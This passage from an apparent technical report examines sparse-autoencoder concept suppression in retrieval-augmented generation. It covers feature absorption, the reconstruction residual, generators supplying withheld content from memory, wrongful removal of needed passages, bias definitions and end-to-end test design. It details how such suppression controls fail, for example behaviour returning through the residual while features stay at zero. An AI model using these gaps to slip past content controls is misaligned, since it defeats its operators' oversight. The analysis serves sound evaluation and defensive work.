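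The pressure to use few features explains why this happens. Suppose $g$ is a direction for hostility and $s$ is a direction for whatever is particular to insults against one group. Both have length 1, they are at right angles, and $s$ occurs only together with $g$. An SAE can rebuild a post $x = g + s$ in two ways:

$$x = 1\cdot g + 1\cdot s \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{g+s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

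Both are exact, but the second needs one active feature instead of two. If the SAE uses the second, the general hostility feature is inactive on the post, so zeroing it changes nothing. Projecting out $g$ would still remove the hostility, because a projection does not depend on how the SAE divides up the vector.

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on this spelling task with a rate:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words with absorption}}{\text{words that a linear probe classifies correctly}}$$

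A word counts as a case of absorption if all the known features for its first letter are inactive and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rate is probably too low, since it misses cases where several features share the absorbed concept. A spelling task also can't show how often absorption affects concepts such as hostility or dangerous knowledge.

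Some newer SAEs reduce absorption. Matryoshka SAEs train nested sets of features, so that a small set has to rebuild the vector on its own. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), this leaves the general feature completely inactive less often, but a "soft" form of absorption remains, in which the general feature tends to weaken as the specific one strengthens. A filter that triggers only when the general hostility feature crosses a threshold could therefore miss some of the most specific insults.

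### What the reconstruction leaves out

A concept can also survive in the reconstruction residual, which many edits add back to protect unrelated content. Cui, Shen and Yang (June 2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that suppressed behaviour could often return, mainly through the residual, while the edited features stayed fixed. A feature that stays at zero therefore does not prove that the behaviour has gone, so operators have to test the system's output.

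The residual is partly systematic. Engels, Smith and Tegmark's *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tried to predict it from the original activation with a linear map, using Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the residual, depending on the SAE, which suggests that SAEs miss whole groups of directions. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same texts as smaller ones. With the number of active features fixed, increasing the size of the SAE left the part that the map could not predict about the same in the middle layers. A larger SAE would probably shrink the residual without eliminating it.

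An operator can check for a particular concept by training a linear classifier on the residuals of labelled texts. If the classifier succeeds, one option is to project the concept out of the residual before adding it back:

$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - z_j)\,w_j + P\,r$$

Here $P$ is a projection like those of INLP, fitted to the residuals. This would preserve most unrelated content while blocking one way the concept can get through, but it requires labelled examples, and its effect in a RAG system is unknown.

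The usual measure of reconstruction quality can also make the residual look much smaller than it is. In many generators, a few extremely large values make one direction account for most of the variance in the activations. An SAE that reproduces this direction gets a high score even if it reproduces everything else poorly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that

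$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1 - w}$$

where $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, $U_{\text{total}}$ is the unexplained share of all the variance and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained share outside that direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33.0 per cent of the rest unexplained. These are results for generators, so they don't tell us whether Shin and Kim's figure of 92.6 per cent for embeddings has the same problem.

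The dominant direction also distorts the choice of features. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by how much zeroing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Many of the top features jointly rebuilt the dominant direction, and zeroing one upset the balance among them. A feature can therefore have a large effect on the output without representing anything an operator wants to suppress. Removing the dominant direction from the activations before training, and adding it back afterwards, made most of the top features reproducible.

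### What the generator supplies instead

If suppression keeps a passage out of the prompt, the generator may decline to answer, give the same content from memory or invent something. A literature search found no study that suppresses a concept in the retriever and then counts these outcomes.

The nearest evidence comes from neutral factual questions. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) took 400 questions from each of three datasets, removed the supporting passages, and let a model search the rest. The table shows percentages for a search that combines embeddings with word matching. The first column comes from a separate test with 1,000 questions per dataset and no search.

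| Dataset | Correct with no search | Passages removed: declined | Passages removed: wrong answer | Passages removed: still correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.6 | 91.3 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| HotpotQA | 59.7 | 66.0 | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| MuSiQue | 34.0 | 72.8 | 17.5 | 9.8 |

The model usually declined, even though it could answer many such questions from memory. Much of the protection therefore seems to depend on the model saying when its search has failed. Replacement could be far more common if an operator lets the generator fall back on its own knowledge. Using a search tool that matched exact words and combined them with AND, OR and NOT lowered the average share of wrong answers from 12.8 to 8.3 per cent. Zeng and colleagues think repeated empty results make it clearer to the model that the evidence is missing, whereas an embedding search always returns something similar.

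Some of the answers that were still correct may come from another passage containing the same fact rather than from the model's memory. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separate the two sources by asking each question under three conditions: with the full database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and retrieval switched off. An answer that is correct with retrieval off must come from the model's weights. If the model answers correctly after the deletion only when retrieval is on, the answer depends on retrieval.

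Across 12,228 deletions, the model produced the deleted fact from memory only 0.11 per cent of the time. It more often produced the fact through retrieval, at a rate that depended on which entries remained. In total, it still produced 0.7 per cent of deleted facts with its original database and 13.6 per cent with databases that had many related entries. For example, an entry on the seat of the US government can still supply "Washington, D.C." after the entry on the capital is deleted. The low figure for memory probably doesn't apply to ordinary generators, because this model was trained to keep facts out of its weights.

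RAG-Safety-Bench gives a better idea of how much harmful content models remember. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave models on-topic articles that didn't contain the answers, the models still answered 4.3 to 18.8 per cent of the harmful questions accurately, presumably from what they had learned in training.

Scattered evidence is a particular problem for private information. *MemCut* (2026) tested deleting 456 facts from the long-term memory of AI agents. Deleting the statement that disclosed a fact made the agents answer fewer questions about it, but 85 to 99 per cent of the facts remained recoverable from indirect evidence. A broader clean-up that searched for related entries still left 48 to 86 per cent recoverable. A filter that hides a tenant's address could likewise leave posts that mention the bus stop outside and the school across the road.

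When a filter removes a document, the text a generator invents in its place can be more harmful than the original. For example, if a filter withholds a leaflet on overdoses because it describes self-harm, and the generator then makes up a figure for the safe dose, the user is in more danger than if they had read the leaflet.

### Removing passages that people need

Some harmless questions can be answered only with passages about harm. A nurse may need to know how much of a drug is lethal, a tenant's lawyer may need a judgment that quotes a landlord's racist remarks, and a historian may need the original propaganda. Suppression could omit the important evidence from answers to these questions and, unlike over-refusal, give the user no sign that anything is wrong. It can also remove more than the intended concept. For example, zeroing the climate feature removed carbon from the results for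 a question about carbon tax credits.

Wrongful removals can outnumber correct ones when unwanted content is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 passages are hostile, and a filter catches 90 per cent of them but also removes 3 per cent of the harmless ones. It removes 900 hostile passages and 2,970 harmless ones, so more than three-quarters of what it removes is harmless. Losing 3 per cent of harmless passages would barely affect average search quality. But if the errors fall mostly on court cases and histories of racism, the filter could remove much of that material.

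Editing queries can also affect many ordinary users. The gate in C²U is meant to leave unrelated queries unchanged, but Duan and colleagues report that C²U edited 71.5 per cent of control queries and applied the maximum rotation to 44.3 per cent. Searches with these queries still returned documents with the right label, but a label such as "product category" is too broad to show whether a user lost the specific document they needed.

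Existing tests provide little evidence about professional users. RAG-Safety-Bench, for example, omits legal and medical advice because the category is poorly defined, so it excludes some of the cases where wrongful removal would be most serious.

### Who decides what counts as biased

C²U defines a concept from 20 example documents, and LEACE defines it from labels. Whoever chooses the examples or labels therefore decides what the system hides. Suppose the housing office uses 20 posts that insult an ethnic group. Members of that group who report discrimination by landlords will mention the same group and districts, and sometimes the same insults. The resulting direction may point towards their reports too, and the filter would then hide evidence of the prejudice it was meant to reduce. An office could also deliberately hide complaints about its own decisions by labelling them as biased.

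Even a numerical definition of fairness requires choosing which shares count as fair. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* aims for equal shares of two groups, but only on questions written so that either group fits. It warns that equal shares are not a general requirement. For example, a fair answer about who suffered housing discrimination in a given period may give the groups very unequal shares.

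The suppression experiments do not test logging, appeal or review, so the argument for them is based on how the edits work. A useful log would record the version of the concept definition, the strength of the edit and the passages that dropped out. The dropped passages are easy to identify with a query edit, because the system can search with both the original and the edited query and compare the results. This is harder if the operator has overwritten the stored embeddings. Logs also contain users' questions, so the operator should limit who can read them and how long they are kept.

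Users can appeal only if they know about the filter. The housing assistant could show a notice when suppression changes the results and offer an unfiltered search to people who need one, such as lawyers and journalists. People whose posts are hidden should also be able to ask for a review by someone other than the person who wrote the definition.

Reviewers should examine example texts, including quotations, denials and reports of abuse, rather than a feature's number or label. Delisle and Tan found that only 44 to 68 per cent of all features had a close match in a separately trained SAE, even after they dealt with the dominant direction. If the operator retrained the SAE, a definition such as "feature 1427 set to zero" would become meaningless, but a set of texts with agreed decisions could still be used to test the new SAE.

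### How close existing tests come

Some studies have followed a biased or unsafe target from the retrieved passages to the answer, but none described here suppresses a concept. Kim and colleagues mainly retrained the retriever, and their run-time query edit strengthened a concept. RAG-Safety-Bench has unsafe targets but no retriever.

*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* controls bias by choosing which documents to place at each position in the prompt. It models the bias of the answers as a weighted sum of the bias at each position, and this sum predicted results for new arrangements in 17 of 24 settings. Some positions had negative weights, so a document biased towards one group could push the answers towards the other. The number of biased passages in the prompt therefore does not by itself predict the bias of the answers.

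That study also identifies a flaw in its own bias score, which counts a refusal as neutral. Suppose a system names men in 120 of 200 answers and women in 80, for a bias of 0.2 towards men. After an edit, it names men 30 times and women 20 times, and refuses the other 150 questions. The score falls to $10/200 = 0.05$, but the bias among the questions it answers is still $10/50 = 0.2$. A test therefore has to report how many questions the system answered alongside the bias.

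### Designing an end-to-end test

A test of the full pipeline should use the same documents, generator and prompt throughout and change only the filter. It needs at least four versions: one with no filter, one with concept suppression, one with a plain document filter and one with no retrieval. The version without retrieval shows what the generator can supply from memory. If the suppression method decodes from an SAE, a fifth version should decode without zeroing any features.

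The questions should include target queries, ordinary control queries and a separate group of legitimate questions about harm, such as the nurse's and the lawyer's. Some control queries should be neutral questions to which an unwanted passage is relevant, like the one about playgrounds. All results should come from the same runs, because an improvement on one measure can hide a loss on another.

| Measure | What to record |
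| --- | --- |
| Unwanted passages for target queries | How many reach the prompt, and at which positions |
| Exposure for control queries | The same counts, to catch unwanted passages that the edit brings in |
| Harm or bias in answers | Harmful content that the answer endorses or explains, and bias among the questions answered |
| Correctness | Accurate answers, with separate scores for legitimate questions about harm |
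| Refusals | Unwillingness to answer and lack of information, counted separately |
| Delay | The typical time to an answer and the time for the slowest 5 per cent |

Comparing the first and third measures shows whether the generator replaces what the filter withholds. Let $u$ be the share of target queries for which an unwanted passage reaches the prompt. If $h_1$ is the rate of harmful answers with such a passage and $h_0$ the rate without one, the overall rate is

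$$H = u\,h_1 + (1 - u)\,h_0$$

Suppression in the retriever lowers $u$, but it cannot bring the overall rate below $h_0$. Llama's accuracy on harmful questions is 41.3 per cent with the answer in its documents and 4.3 per cent without it, and C²U reduces $u$ from 94.7 to 90.5 per cent. If we combine these figures as a rough illustration, the overall rate would fall only from 39.3 to 37.8 per cent. The figures come from different collections, and an unwanted document in the top five need not contain the answer, so the calculation shows only that a small change in retrieval can have very little effect on the answers.

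Detecting such a small change would take a large test. With 346 questions per version, as in the balanced set of RAG-Safety-Bench, the standard error of the difference between two independent groups would be about 3.7 percentage points, more than twice the expected effect. Asking every version the same questions would reduce the error, but the test would probably still need thousands of questions.

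Suppression needs to be compared with a strong document filter. The filter in Duan and colleagues' main comparison performed very unevenly. It reduced the share of target queries with an unwanted result by 38.3 points on ArXiv, against 5.7 for C²U, but by only 0.9 points on Amazon, against 6.3 for C²U. Beating such a weak filter on Amazon is weak evidence that suppression is better than filtering.

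A fairer comparison would give both methods the same labelled examples. One would use them to edit vectors and the other to train a classifier that drops passages. The tester would set both to cause the same loss on control queries and then compare the harmful answers that remain. A second filter with perfect labels would show how much any passage filter could achieve. When a filter drops a passage, the next one in the ranking should replace it, so that shorter prompts don't make the filter look faster.
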